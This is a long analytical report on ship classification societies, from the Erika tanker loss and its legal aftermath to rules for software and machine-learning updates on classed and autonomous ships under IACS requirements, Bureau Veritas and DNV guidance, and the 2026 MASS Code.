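The repairs may have made things worse. Some of the original deck plates were 16 mm thick. The yard had none of that thickness, so it offered 14 mm plates, reportedly on the grounds that the difference was within the 25% tolerance for wear. In some places it fitted 12 mm plates, as a disc cut from the wreck confirmed. A 12 mm plate is exactly 25% thinner than a 16 mm one, so by that reasoning it had no corrosion margin even when new. CPEM also found that nobody had checked the welds with X-rays or ultrasound, even in sensitive areas.

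The owner and the society had a few months at most to plan the renewal survey, while CPEM says planning should start almost a year ahead. The surveyor wasn't always present during the work. RINA's head office didn't receive the thickness measurements for analysis until September, when the ship was already trading again.

Information about similar ships could have helped. The Erika was one of eight sister ships, most of which had structural problems at some point. Another needed 650 tonnes of new steel in 2000, compared with the Erika's 100 tonnes in 1998. IACS members classed all eight but did not exchange information about them, and MarineLink reported that RINA had not gathered this information. An examiner of AI models could make the same mistake by treating models built on a shared base as separate cases.

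Oil companies inspected the Erika seven times in its last year or so, on top of the port inspections. None of their inspectors examined the ballast tanks, usually because the ship was loading or unloading. They relied instead on documents and on what successive masters told them. The seven inspections were much weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of what the inspectors knew about the tanks came from the same few people.

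One port inspection reduced the scrutiny of the ship. After the Stavanger inspection, when the ship's risk score would have been about 40, Norway asked other ports to give it priority. The check of certificates at Porto Torres found nothing wrong, which cancelled the priority, and the score was then no higher than 12.

Classification societies have since repeated some of these mistakes. The converted ore carrier Stellar Daisy was lost in 2017. The Marshall Islands' investigation found that structural damage had been seen in dry dock in 2011, 2012 and 2015, but that assessments had failed to establish its cause, gCaptain reported.

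### An owner who pays and can leave

A shipowner pays the society that judges the ship, and can move the ship to another society. If a surveyor demands a costly repair, the owner may switch to a competitor that requires less work, and the first society then loses the fee and all influence over the ship. A society can be free of shipowners' control, as IACS requires, and still want to keep them as clients, so it is hard to accept the National Academies' statement that societies have no conflict of interest with the parties they serve.

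It is less clear that this conflict caused the loss of the Erika. RINA's first survey report was harsh, so the ship's manager put off the transfer for three months, until the Bureau Veritas certificate was running out. Bureau Veritas had already demanded repairs, and the IACS transfer agreement required RINA to take over those demands. CPEM wrote that the economics of operating such ships limited what societies could do, and that freight rates didn't cover costs unless owners cut maintenance drastically. But it did not show that RINA had knowingly lowered its standards to win the client.

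RINA also certified the manager's safety procedures, again at the manager's expense. In August 1999 its auditors found serious failings and recommended that Malta suspend the certificate, even though the manager was paying RINA. Only Malta, as the public authority, could suspend it, and it did not act.

Some critics object to one society doing both class and statutory work. Okere (2007), in *The Contemporary Perception of Classification Societies from a Legal Perspective*, noted that a couple of maritime states had suggested societies keep to one role. Separating the roles would remove one conflict of interest, but the owner would still pay for classification. It would also mean two sets of surveyors, and each might assume the other had checked a tank.

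### Transfer rules, audits and public records

CPEM recommended that when a ship changes classification societies, the old society give the new one its complete file on the ship. Regulation (EC) No 391/2009, the European Union's law on recognised organisations, now requires this. The new society may issue certificates only after the owner has completed any overdue surveys or conditions of class, so an owner can't escape an overdue repair by changing societies. This rule would not have stopped the Erika in December 1999, because its last condition of class was not yet overdue.

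Under the regulation, the European Commission also assesses each recognised society at least every two years, and can fine it up to 5% of its average turnover or withdraw its recognition. The societies must set up an independent body to assess and certify their quality systems.

IACS changed its audits at about the same time. Previously, auditors employed by IACS checked its members. For example, according to MarineLink, IACS audited the relevant ABS surveys itself after the loss of the Prestige, but at ABS's request let observers from IMO, the European Union, the Bahamas and the tanker owners' association accompany the auditors.

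In its *Commitments Offered to the European Commission under Article 9 of Council Regulation*, IACS promised to hand this work to outside certification bodies by January 2011. It offered the commitments to settle a competition case that was partly about how it treated societies outside the association. Each society chooses its own certification body, just as a shipowner chooses a society, so the client still chooses the examiner. The problem is probably milder for societies, because a national accreditation body oversees the certifier.

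Port authorities put pressure on societies in a different way. The Paris MoU, a group of European and North Atlantic authorities, publishes a performance table of recognised organisations based on ship detentions. Since 2011 it has also considered a society's record when deciding how often to inspect a ship. Its members inspect high-risk ships about every six months and low-risk ships every two to three years. An owner who chooses a lenient society can therefore lose time in port, which works against the incentive to shop around.

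### Whether inspections and the choice of society make a difference

Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, analysed 4,080 inspections by the Swedish maritime authority between 1996 and 2001. They statistically modelled the number of deficiencies that inspectors recorded, accounting for characteristics such as the ship's age, type and flag. Inspectors recorded 63% fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection.

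The inspection probably doesn't account for all of this large effect. Inspectors pick ships that look risky, and a ship chosen in a bad month tends to look better later even if nobody intervenes. Recorded deficiencies also depend on where the inspector looked. The Erika's recorded deficiencies fell from eleven at Stavanger to none at Porto Torres, which would count as a 100% improvement.

In *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (2009), the same researchers used data on more than 26,000 inspections around the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2006 to estimate how much each factor contributed to the differences in detention risk. The ship's age accounted for 40%, the recognised organisation for 31% and the place of inspection for 17%.

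A ship's society helps predict whether inspectors will detain it, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the quality of the surveys, because owners choose their societies. A society with many detained ships may survey badly, or it may accept neglected ships that others would turn away. Controlling for age and flag removes some of this bias, but inspection records don't include the owner's maintenance budget. The 17% for place is another reason for caution, since it suggests that inspectors in different ports apply different standards or see different ships.

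Neither study measures whether class surveys prevent ships from breaking up. That would be difficult because structural losses are rare and nearly all large ships are in class, so there are few unclassed ones to compare them with.

### What the courts decided

In January 2008 the Paris criminal court convicted RINA, the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total of causing pollution through negligence. The court held RINA negligent for renewing the ship's certificate after an inspection that fell below professional standards, and fined it €375,000. In 2010 the court of appeal put the damages at about €200 million, although RINA was not the only party liable for them.

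In September 2012 France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, upheld RINA's conviction and its civil liability. An international convention on oil pollution directs most claims to the shipowner and protects various others who work for the ship, unless they acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result. The court held that RINA's conduct had been reckless in this sense, so the convention did not protect it.

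Spain sued ABS in New York and lost. In 2010 the trial court ruled that ABS owed coastal states no duty that could support the claim, and said that creating one would expand liability too far. The federal appeals court upheld the result in August 2012 on narrower grounds. It assumed, without deciding, that a classification society has a duty not to act recklessly towards coastal states, and found that Spain hadn't produced enough evidence of recklessness to justify a trial.

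Recklessness was central to both final rulings, which came within a month of each other. In the French case, a surveyor saw thinned steel in the tank that later failed and let the ship sail 18 days before it broke up. In the American case, there was no agreed cause of failure, and the ship had been through several months of heavy use since its last survey. These different facts make the two outcomes less contradictory than they look. The law also differed, since the French case began with a criminal offence that requires only negligence.

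The societies' usual defence, that they don't control a ship between surveys, is fairly strong for the Prestige if contact damage at St Petersburg did weaken the hull. It is much weaker for the Erika, because corrosion doesn't destroy a sound structure in 18 days.

Another argument against holding classification societies liable is that a survey fee is tiny compared with the cost of an oil spill, and the shipowner already carries insurance. The House of Lords accepted a version of this argument in 1995 in the case of the Nicholas H, a cargo ship that sank after a surveyor let it sail with temporary repairs. The court held that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care, partly because societies would otherwise need a further layer of insurance. The drawback is that if societies rarely pay for bad surveys, they mainly risk their reputations.

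European law takes a middle course on liability for statutory work. Under Directive 2009/15/EC, a flag administration that a court holds liable for a casualty can recover money from the recognised organisation whose negligence caused it. Except in cases of gross negligence, member states may cap the amount, but not below €4 million for death or injury and €2 million for property damage. The minimum for property damage is about 1% of the damages in the Erika case.

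## Software updates and machine learning on classed ships

Surveyors had several years to notice the corrosion in the Erika's ballast tanks, but a supplier may need only minutes to replace the program that controls a ship's rudder. Classification societies therefore set rules for how people change software and what they must record, and then check the records.

The main rules are in IACS's *Computer-based systems* (2023), or Unified Requirement E22, one of the minimum standards that IACS members share. The current third revision applies to ships contracted for construction from 1 July 2024 and is optional guidance for others. The requirement sorts systems by what could happen if they failed.

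| Category | Consequence of failure | Examples | What the society checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | No dangerous situation | Entertainment, closed-circuit television, fuel monitoring | Normally nothing |
| II | Danger could follow eventually | Fuel oil treatment, alarms for propulsion machinery | Design documents, tests and changes |
| III | Danger or catastrophe could follow immediately | Steering, propulsion control, power management | The same as for category II |

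Categories II and III require the same documents and tests, although category III systems face stricter technical limits, for example on wireless links. The boundary between I and II therefore matters most. The examples are only guidance, because the same system can be more critical on one ship than on another.

### Who is responsible for the software

The supplier has to give every version of each software component a unique identity and test the system before a surveyor sees it. At a minimum, this testing includes black-box tests, in which testers feed in inputs and observe the outputs without looking at the code. A surveyor then watches a factory test, and the supplier's report lists the software versions installed during the test.

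The systems integrator makes the separate systems work together. During construction the integrator is normally the shipyard, which tests each system again on board and then tests them all in combination. A surveyor attends both rounds of tests for category II and III systems.

After delivery, the owner becomes the integrator unless it appoints someone else and tells the society. Responsibility for changes can therefore pass to a company that employs no software engineers. The owner must make sure that procedures for changes exist on board and are followed, and that each change is recorded. The supplier must test changes in-house before installation. Changes include new hardware and altered settings as well as new code.

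Before each change, the people responsible must analyse its impact. They work out how critical the change is, which documents it makes out of date, what tests it needs, whom to inform, and whether anyone else has to approve it first. E22 does not list changes that always need the society's approval, so whether a change needs it depends on the analysis.

The procedure is probably weakest where the owner and supplier judge whether an update is important enough to wait for the classification society's review, because they usually want it installed soon. If they wrongly treat a major change as minor, they skip the review that might have caught the mistake.

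### An update to a power-management controller

Suppose that a ship has two generators running, each able to supply 1,000 kW, and a third on standby. Its power-management controller starts the third when demand is high. If a running generator fails, the controller switches off less important equipment to avoid overloading the other one. The supplier proposes to replace version 4.2 of the software with version 4.3, which waits 30 seconds instead of 10 before starting the standby generator, to avoid unnecessary starts. (The ship and the update are imaginary.)

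The impact analysis comes first. A blackout could disable steering immediately, so the controller is in category III and the change is critical. The system description that the society approved when the ship was new gives the old waiting time, so the owner has good reason to ask the society to approve the change in advance, and does so.

The supplier tests version 4.3 ashore on simulated generators. When the ship is next in port, engineers save a copy of version 4.2 and its settings, install the new version and confirm that the controller shows the right version number.

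E22 then requires two kinds of check on board. The first tests whether the change works, so the crew raises demand and times the start of the third generator. The second is a regression test, which checks whether the update has damaged functions it should not have affected. For the regression test, the crew disconnects one of the two running generators while the ship is drawing 1,200 kW. That load is 120% of the other generator's capacity, so the controller must shed at least 200 kW within seconds.

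Suppose the controller reacts too late and the second generator cuts out as well. The crew goes back to version 4.2. E22 requires that such a rollback be possible and that the root cause be investigated. The supplier finds that both functions used the same timer, separates them and issues version 4.3.1, which goes through the whole process again. This time it passes the tests, and the controller returns to service. The change record states the purpose of the update, what changed, the main conclusions of the impact analysis, the new version number and the test results.

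Rollback helped here because someone noticed the fault. If the crew had tested only the new waiting time, the fault would have stayed hidden until a generator failed at sea.

The society could examine this update before installation because the owner asked for approval. If the owner had not asked, a surveyor would normally have checked the record at the next annual survey, possibly more than a year later.

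### Security patches

Two further IACS requirements deal with cyber attacks on ships contracted on or after 1 July 2024. *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023), or E26, covers the whole ship. *Cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment* (2023), or E27, covers individual systems but not the functioning of their software, which E22 covers. E27 requires suppliers to submit a plan for managing changes, according to ABS's *IACS UR E27 Cybersecurity Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

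Under E26, the owner must keep an up-to-date inventory of hardware and software for the ship's whole life. Before a remote update, the owner must obtain a report from the supplier confirming that the supplier has tested the patch for effectiveness and side effects. Someone on board must accept the connection, and authorised staff must be able to stop the update at any time and restore a previous safe configuration.

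The owner shows records of all this at the first annual survey, and at later ones if the society asks. At the renewal survey, the owner must demonstrate again that the inventory matches what is on board and that the software is up to date, for example by checking versions on running systems. Between renewals, the society may be relying mainly on these records.

Some certificates add their own conditions. An ABS certificate for a ship automation system requires ABS engineers to review any modification that might significantly affect the system's cyber resilience. As with E22, someone has to decide whether a modification might have a significant effect before ABS learns of it.

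Leaving an approved system unpatched isn't always safe, because a program can become unsafe without changing when an attacker discovers a flaw in it. An owner who refuses every update keeps the version the surveyor saw, along with its known weaknesses.

### What Bureau Veritas recommends for machine learning

An engineer who separates two timers in a program can explain which functions the change should affect. But retraining a machine-learning model may alter most of its weights at once, and nobody can reliably tell from the weights which behaviours will differ. A supplier can record that it added 10,000 images of ships in fog to the training data, but only tests can show how that changed the model's performance in daylight.

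Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025) covers this in more detail than E22 does. It contains recommendations rather than class rules, and it excludes language models and the integration of machine-learning systems into larger systems. The second exclusion is a little odd, since the main example is a model that helps a ship navigate and avoid collisions, which would normally be part of a larger system.

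Bureau Veritas distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which adapts, operates and supervises it. The provider and deployer first document the system's concept of operations, which describes its purpose and intended use, and its operational envelope, which sets out its limits and what happens when parts of it fail. Approval of whole autonomous ships also uses the terms "concept of operations" and "operational envelope". The later stages of the system's life cycle are preparing data, training and evaluating a model, validating the complete system in real conditions, and monitoring and maintaining it.

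The risk assessment covers all of these stages. For each risk, it lists the hazard, causes, consequences and safeguards. One such risk is silent failure, in which a model gets worse without setting off any alarm. Bureau Veritas may require a new assessment if the system becomes more complex, enters a new environment or performs significantly worse. The deployer specifies how often to repeat the assessment and what else should prompt a new one.

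The deployer also proposes the scores that the system must maintain in service, and the society can reject them as too lenient. Bureau Veritas gives a maximum error rate of 0.3 as an example of a limit it might find too lenient.

However, average scores can hide weak results. In a sample evaluation, the boxes that a model draws around ships must overlap the correct boxes by at least 0.75 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model passes with an average of 0.77, although its lowest score is 0.69. Retraining makes this problem worse. If 5% of the test images show night scenes, a retrained model could lose 20 percentage points of accuracy at night, gain just over one point by day, and keep the same overall accuracy.

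Once the system is in use, the deployer monitors the quality of its inputs, the accuracy of its outputs, whether it stays within its intended use, and how operators interact with it. Automatic safeguards respond when a monitoring score leaves the agreed range. In one sample incident, bad weather fills the radar signal with noise, the system gives a false collision warning, and the crew switches to manual control. The report proposes retraining the model on noisy data at the next maintenance but doesn't set a date for it, as a condition of class would have done.

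Monitoring accuracy at sea is harder than these examples suggest. The system can log its own confidence, but a model can be confident and wrong, and someone has to know the right answers to calculate an error rate.

### Retraining and learning in service

Bureau Veritas expects deployers to retrain models, and its sample maintenance report includes the installation of a retrained model. Every update should go through each stage of the life cycle, and the deployer should report new evaluation, validation and risk results.

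The system needs a new approval when a change affects its operational context, which includes the concept of operations and the operational envelope. Extending an unchanged model to icy waters would therefore require approval, while retraining it for the same waters might not, even if its behaviour changed a lot. The agreed scores give some protection, but the rule still seems too permissive for a model that helps to steer a ship.

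The guidance also allows a model to learn in service, though a qualified expert should continuously supervise, interpret and document the learning. Learning in service is hard to reconcile with sending every update through the whole life cycle. A model that adjusted itself after each encounter with another ship might change dozens of times a day, and nobody could validate every version. The practical answer is probably to keep the model in use frozen while a copy learns, then test the copy and install it if it passes.

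DNV's recommended practice *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (RP-0671, 2023) applies to many industries besides shipping. It is built around the assurance case, an argument in which the people responsible for a system make claims about it, give evidence for them, and explain why the evidence is good enough. (A safety case is an assurance case about safety.) DNV's *AssuranceOps* gives an example in which the claim is that a ship can navigate safely in fog. That claim depends on narrower ones, such as that the vision model copes with reduced visibility and that the navigation system remains robust in those conditions.

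When something changes, the team works out which claims it affects, gathers new evidence for those and reuses the existing evidence for the others. This could save a lot of work if an update affects only the operators' display. It would save less when the team retrains the vision model, because retraining it on images of fog can change how it performs in clear weather. The team might reuse its evidence about the camera or the emergency shutdown, but it would need to test the model again in all conditions.

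DNV also expects retraining. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025) gives it as an example of the frequent updates the practice has to deal with. When DNV launched the practice, it said that assurance should happen continuously, or at least as often as the system changes (DNV, 2023). On that basis, learning in service is acceptable if the evidence can be updated as often as the system changes, and DNV's descriptions of the practice don't call for a frozen model.

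DNV went further in the same statement, saying that a conventional certificate, valid for three to five years, "could be invalidated with each collected data point". This applies, at most, to systems that learn from each data point. A frozen model does not change however many images it processes, although those images may show that it was never good enough.

Bureau Veritas gives a deployer more concrete instructions, but DNV has the better method for deciding which evidence a change has undermined, and a developer could use both.

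### A certified man-overboard detector

In April 2026, the company Zelim announced that Lloyd's Register had certified ZOE, Zelim's computer-vision system for detecting people who fall from ships. Zelim trained it on more than 9.5 million labelled objects. In a 90-day trial on the cruise ship Ambition, ZOE detected 97% of simulated falls, according to a press release published by The Maritime Executive, *Zelim’s ZOE Becomes First Fully Certified Man-Overboard Detection System* (2026).

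Lloyd's Register certified ZOE to the 2020 edition of an international standard, ISO 21195. Zelim's announcement gives the edition but no version number for the software or the model, so readers can't tell from it whether the ZOE on another ship is the version that passed.

The standard, ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2020), defines narrow conditions, with waves of up to 2.5 metres, no rain or snow, and a ship speed of up to 25 knots. Testers use a manikin of a specified size. ISO warns that systems may perform worse in other conditions or with people of other sizes, by an amount nobody can currently quantify. Zelim promotes ZOE as able to detect children but acknowledges that the ISO assessment doesn't require this.

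Suppose Zelim retrains ZOE to reduce false alarms. The standard has no section on software changes or retesting, so whether Zelim must repeat any tests presumably depends on its arrangement with Lloyd's Register. ISO is reviewing the standard and could add such a section. E22 might not apply, since it covers only functions subject to class requirements. If Zelim followed the Bureau Veritas guidance, it would evaluate and validate the new model and reassess its risks, but it might not need a new approval, because the system's purpose and limits would be the same.

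Repeating the sea trial after every retraining would be slow, and a short trial might miss a serious decline. If the new model missed 6% of falls instead of 3%, testers would need about 750 simulated falls with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A cheaper method would be to run the old and new models on the same recordings and examine any fall that only the old one detected. Zelim would have to keep those recordings out of its training data, because a model may do well on footage it was trained on. A smaller number of new test falls at sea could then show whether the cameras, software and alarms still work together.

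### What a version number establishes

Version control can establish which software is running. A fingerprint calculated from the files is better for this than a version number typed in by hand, which can stay the same when the files change. The record must also include settings. Even with identical weights, a system that detects people would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people if its alarm threshold were stricter.

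The software version is useful as a validity condition, meaning a stated fact that must stay true for an assessment to hold. One proposal would record software versions on autonomous ships' certificates, which would make it easier to check whether the version has changed.

A system may behave unacceptably even if its software version matches the approved one. Salt may have built up on a camera lens, the owner may have moved the camera, or the ship may have started sailing in weather that the tests didn't cover. The approved version may also have had a fault that the tests missed. Dropping a manikin overboard at each annual survey would test the system in its current condition on that ship and catch some of these problems.

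## The 2026 international code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which covers ships on which software or people ashore do work that a crew would otherwise do on board. The code has been in effect since 1 July 2026, but governments don't have to apply it. Approval is based on a written description of the ship and its intended use, and several provisions deal with later changes to the software.

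The Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard, and IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable. It applies only to ships whose technology augments or replaces functions that people on board would otherwise carry out, so a lot of automation alone isn't enough. Such a ship can still have a crew, and it should always have a human master, who may work ashore only when nobody is on board.

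A flag administration uses the Code where it considers the existing treaties impracticable or insufficient for an autonomous ship. The general test is whether the ship is as safe as people would expect a conventional ship to be. Because the Code is voluntary, nearly every provision is worded with "should".

### From a concept of operations to a certificate

The party that applies for approval, called the submitter, first writes the concept of operations. IMO's template for this document covers the ship's functions and key systems, its limits, its responses when something goes wrong, and the part that people play on board and ashore. The document is the basis for each of five steps:

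1. Preliminary design development. The submitter adds a high-level risk assessment and drafts an "approval basis", which sets out the requirements the ship will have to meet.
2. Preliminary design approval. The submitter assesses the risks in detail, divides the tasks between people and machines, lists deviations from existing rules and submits a test plan. The plan should cover wrong or unexpected inputs as well as equipment failures.
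3. Testing and simulation. IMO recommends simulating the control system or testing a model first, but says that simulation should not replace full-scale testing.
4. Final approval. The submitter summarises the evidence that the ship meets the approval basis, and a surveyor carries out the initial survey.
5. Operation, under any conditions that the flag administration has imposed.

The steps can overlap, and IMO expects submitters to revise the documents several times. In step 4 the submitter also proposes what surveyors should inspect once the ship is in service. The submitter probably understands the system best, but may have to pay for the surveys. Flag administrations therefore need enough expertise to recognise when a proposal includes too little inspection, and many lack it.

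The flag administration or a recognised organisation then issues a MASS Safety Certificate. The attached record describes the concept of operations, gives the survey requirements for each system and lists the remote operations centres approved for the ship. These centres are places away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions. Each centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

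A provisional certificate lets a ship start operating during step 3, before its full-scale test. By then the submitter should have tested the individual systems, and the flag administration should have accepted any simulation results and approved the updated design documents. The certificate limits the ship's operation to a stated period and area, and the submitter should provide extra safeguards during the tests. Under the adopted text, the flag administration issues these certificates. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026) notes that it was unclear before adoption whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue them.

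### The operational envelope and fallback states

Consider an imaginary container ship that sails without a crew between two ports 40 nautical miles apart. Its operational envelope allows waves of up to 2 metres, visibility of at least 1 nautical mile, and no more than eight other ships within six nautical miles. (IMO's template suggests a traffic limit of this kind but leaves the number blank.)

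Each autonomous system on the ship also has its own limits, which the Code calls its operational design domain. If salt covers one camera, that camera is outside its limits, but the ship can continue in a "degraded state" as long as its radar and other cameras keep the whole ship within its envelope.

If fog reduces visibility to half a mile, the ship has left its envelope and should enter a fallback state that the designers defined in advance, such as stopping and holding position. If the ship can't hold position, the people in charge turn to a contingency plan, which might mean dropping anchor and calling a tug.

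The systems check the weather and traffic continuously, so they track changes in a ship's surroundings much better than an annual survey does. But these checks don't show how well the software is performing in those conditions. If a retrained vision model stopped recognising kayaks, the ship would carry on in clear weather, still within every limit of its envelope.

### How the Code deals with changes

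Five parts of the Code apply when something changes or may have changed.

| Section | When it applies | What should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.2.2.1 to 5.2.2.3 | At the start, then on the usual annual, intermediate and renewal dates | A surveyor inspects and tests the autonomous functions |
| 5.2.2.4 | After a major repair, renewal or modification, which may include an update that may affect software compatibility, security and stability | An additional survey |
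| 6.4.2 | When a change to systems or assumptions alters the concept of operations | The submitter or owner repeats the affected part of the risk assessment |
| 8.2.5 | On any hardware, software, operational or management change | Someone re-evaluates the concept of operations |
| 10.2 | Throughout the software's life | Testing and assurance that the software remains effective |

Under the code, additional surveys take place after a modification, whereas class rules require a surveyor to attend alterations that affect class. Under Section 5.2.2.4 alone, a ship could sail with new software that no outsider had examined.

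Its software example is also narrow. It covers compatibility, security and stability, meaning whether programs work together, resist attack and keep running. An update could be satisfactory in all three ways and still make the ship turn later for oncoming traffic. The list of examples is open-ended, so a flag administration could treat such an update as major, but it would have to decide that without guidance from the text.

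Section 6.4.2 depends on the concept of operations, which is a high-level document. IMO's example of a change is a remote operations centre whose staff are approved to control one ship and then take on a second. Sending the container ship on a new route would also change the concept of operations. Giving its collision-avoidance model new weights might not, because the statement that the ship avoids collisions using radar and cameras would still be true. Bureau Veritas's guidance on machine learning has a similar weakness.

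Section 8.2.5 calls for re-evaluation after any change, even a corrected spelling mistake on a display. But the Code doesn't specify who should do the re-evaluation and has no provision for reporting the result, so an owner could comply by adding a sentence to a file.

IMO also lists the documents to be resubmitted if the approved concept, assumptions or conditions change. These include the risk assessment, drawings, division of tasks and approval basis, but not the test plan or test reports, though a flag administration can ask for those as well. Section 10.2 does call for testing throughout the software's life, but it doesn't specify how often or who should see the results.

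IMO (2026) presented the Code as a way to bring "AI-enabled" ships safely into global shipping, but the Code never mentions AI or machine learning. It says that software should be explainable for all decision-making processes, but engineers can't yet fully explain the decisions of a large neural network. Section 8.2.5 of the Code, like Bureau Veritas's guidance, is hard to reconcile with learning in service.

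### A collision-avoidance update on one route

Suppose the container ship runs version 5.1 of its collision-avoidance software, and the supplier offers version 5.2 with two apparent improvements. The supplier has retrained the vision model to recognise small boats better, and has raised the minimum distance at which the ship may pass another from 300 metres to 500 metres.

The owner starts by re-evaluating the concept of operations. The route, weather limits and fallback states are the same, so the owner could reasonably conclude that the document needs no changes. On that reading, section 6.4.2 doesn't require the owner to repeat any of the risk assessment.

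But the channel into one of the ports is only 600 metres wide, so two ships that each keep 75 metres from the edge pass at most 450 metres apart. That is enough for version 5.1's minimum passing distance but not for version 5.2's. Although the wider distance would be safer in open water, it would be dangerous in the channel, because version 5.2 would find no acceptable course when it met another ship and might stop in the middle of the traffic.

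The update needs an additional survey only if it is a major modification, and the Code doesn't say who decides whether it is. The flag administration may decide how much of the risk assessment needs repeating, and it or its recognised organisation would carry out any survey. Neither can act until it knows about the update, and the Code doesn't require the owner to report one. So the owner and supplier first decide whether the update is a major modification, much as they do under E22, the IACS requirement for shipboard software.

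They would probably rely on the supplier's impact analysis and tests. The ship's records would be better evidence, because they show the traffic on this route. Under the Code, ships should keep at least 30 days of data. If the ship meets ten others a day in the channel, that is about 300 encounters. The supplier could run version 5.2 on all of them, which in this case would make the fault obvious almost immediately.

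A rarer fault could easily escape the same check. Even if version 5.2 handled all 300 encounters correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or one failure every ten days on this route. Also, once the new version steers differently in a replay, the recorded movements of the other ship no longer show how it would have responded. To test that, the supplier would need a simulator and then a trial at sea.

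A flag administration that knew about the 500-metre setting would have good reason to ask for a survey. The surveyor could watch the ship pass others in the channel and check that the remote operators can take over in time. If the administration waited for the next annual survey, the data from before the update might have been deleted.

### Whether a missed software survey ends the certificate

An owner might install version 5.2 and never ask for a survey. Under section 5.6.1, a certificate ceases to be valid in three cases: the owner does not have the relevant surveys completed "within the periods specified", the certificate lacks a required endorsement, or the ship moves to another state's flag.

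A missed annual survey would end the certificate. The Code sets the survey's due date by the calendar used for other statutory surveys, and the certificate must be endorsed afterwards.

A missed survey after a software update doesn't clearly fall under any of the three. Section 5.2.2.4 sets no period for an additional survey, and the Code provides for endorsements only after annual and intermediate surveys. On the Code's plain wording, the certificate remains valid.

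However, "after" a modification could mean before the ship sails again, and the survey requirements in the ship's record could include a deadline. An owner about to lose a certificate would certainly object to the second argument, because section 5.6.1 refers to periods specified in the Code's own sections on surveys, and the record is a separate document.

Oddly, a change of flag ends the certificate at once, even if nothing on board changes, while replacing the software that steers the ship does not. IMO could fix this in the mandatory version of the code by setting a deadline, for example before the ship next operates autonomously with the new software.

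A flag administration could presumably withdraw the certificate, although the Code gives no grounds for doing so. The classification society could also suspend the ship's class if the owner had made an alteration affecting class without a surveyor. Either body would first have to learn of the update.

### IACS's proposal to record the software version

Checking whether a ship still runs its approved software would be easier if the ship's papers named the approved version. IACS's *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026), submitted on 20 March, proposed adding the certified version to the records of both ships and remote operations centres. The records would allow for later updates and would show, by version number, when a new verification or survey was due. IACS noted that the draft Code already linked additional surveys and the re-evaluation of the concept of operations to software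 changes.

The record for the container ship might have listed version 5.1 as certified, with only a written check required for later versions beginning with 5 and a survey required for version 6.0. A port inspector could have compared the record with the running system in a few minutes. But under this rule, version 5.2 would have needed only a written check, even though it could stop the ship in the channel.

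Suppliers choose their own version numbers, however, so a supplier could avoid a survey by numbering a large change as a minor one. To prevent this, the society would have to agree with the supplier beforehand which kinds of change require a new first digit. A change to any safety limit, such as the passing distance, would be a good candidate.

IMO's committee passed the proposal to the working group that was finalising the forms. It also noted a view that the forms might need simplifying. IACS itself wanted shorter records that would refer to the concept of operations instead of repeating its details.

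IMO did not adopt the idea of a separate entry for the software version in the final forms. The certificate has spaces for the version number of the attached record and the date of any major modification. The record's list of key systems includes a general description of each one, and a flag administration could write the software version there. The committee's account of the working group's results does not include the group's reason for leaving out a separate entry.

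The omission matters less on ships with the software inventory that E26 requires. But the inventory lists only what the owner has installed, and a surveyor also needs to know which version the flag administration approved.

### What the classification societies add

IACS's position paper *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)* calls the lack of clear requirements the main obstacle to autonomous ships. In a 2017 review, IACS found that 191 of its resolutions required a human on board. The paper also argues that nobody can clearly define or properly carry out verification without specific requirements for autonomous systems' hardware and software.

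IACS is writing joint recommendations on risk assessment and on communications, and is considering others on remote operations centres and the concept of operations. A recommendation on deciding which software updates need a survey would be at least as useful, but the paper doesn't list one.

Until the societies agree on more, the answer may depend on whose guidance the owner follows. Under Bureau Veritas's guidance, version 5.2 might not need a new approval. Under DNV's method, the team would recheck the safety claims the update affects, presumably including the claim that the ship can pass others safely in the channel. DNV's method therefore seems more likely to expose the problem.

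ABS emphasizes human supervision. Kei (2026), an ABS vice-president, writes in *MASS Momentum* that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. Supervision makes a bad update less dangerous because a person can step in, but it is less reliable just after an update. Operators who have watched version 5.1 for a year know where it tends to struggle, and version 5.2 may struggle in different situations.

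The second stage of Japan's MEGURI 2040 project is testing remote supervision with four ships and two remote operations centres, IMO reports. If either centre could operate any of the four ships, the Code would call for eight centre certificates as well as four ship certificates. Unlike corrosion, a faulty update at one centre could affect all four ships on the same day.

The Code partly allows for this. It calls for additional surveys of a centre after major modifications, much as it does for a ship. If a centre's certificate for one ship is no longer valid, the flag administration should review the effect on that ship's own certificate and on the other certificates it has issued for the centre.

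### The timetable to a mandatory code in 2032

According to IACS, IMO originally aimed to complete the voluntary code in 2025 and a mandatory one in 2028. The voluntary code arrived a year late. IMO now plans to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, through a new chapter of SOLAS. In May several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group kept the dates but accepted that it might have to revisit the 2030 target.

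Before then, governments and companies will report on how the voluntary code works in practice, in what IMO calls an experience-building phase and Shipping Australia compares to a stress test. In May the working group ran out of time to design the phase, so the committee put it on the agenda for its next session, which IMO's *Meeting Summaries and Schedule* lists for 14 to 18 December 2026. At that session the committee is also due to consider adding the MASS Safety Certificate to the list of documents that ships must carry, according to ABS (2026).

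The working group's draft tasks for December include a reporting template and specifications for a shared data store. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea wants standardised data and strict deadlines. Some delegations have warned against making the reporting too burdensome.

Adding the software version to the report template would be a small change, and it would let IMO see whether faults tend to follow updates and whether ships running the same version have the same fault. Without it, the same fault could appear on several ships without anyone connecting the cases, which was also a problem with the Erika and its sister ships.

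## Medical software and high-risk AI: changes approved in advance

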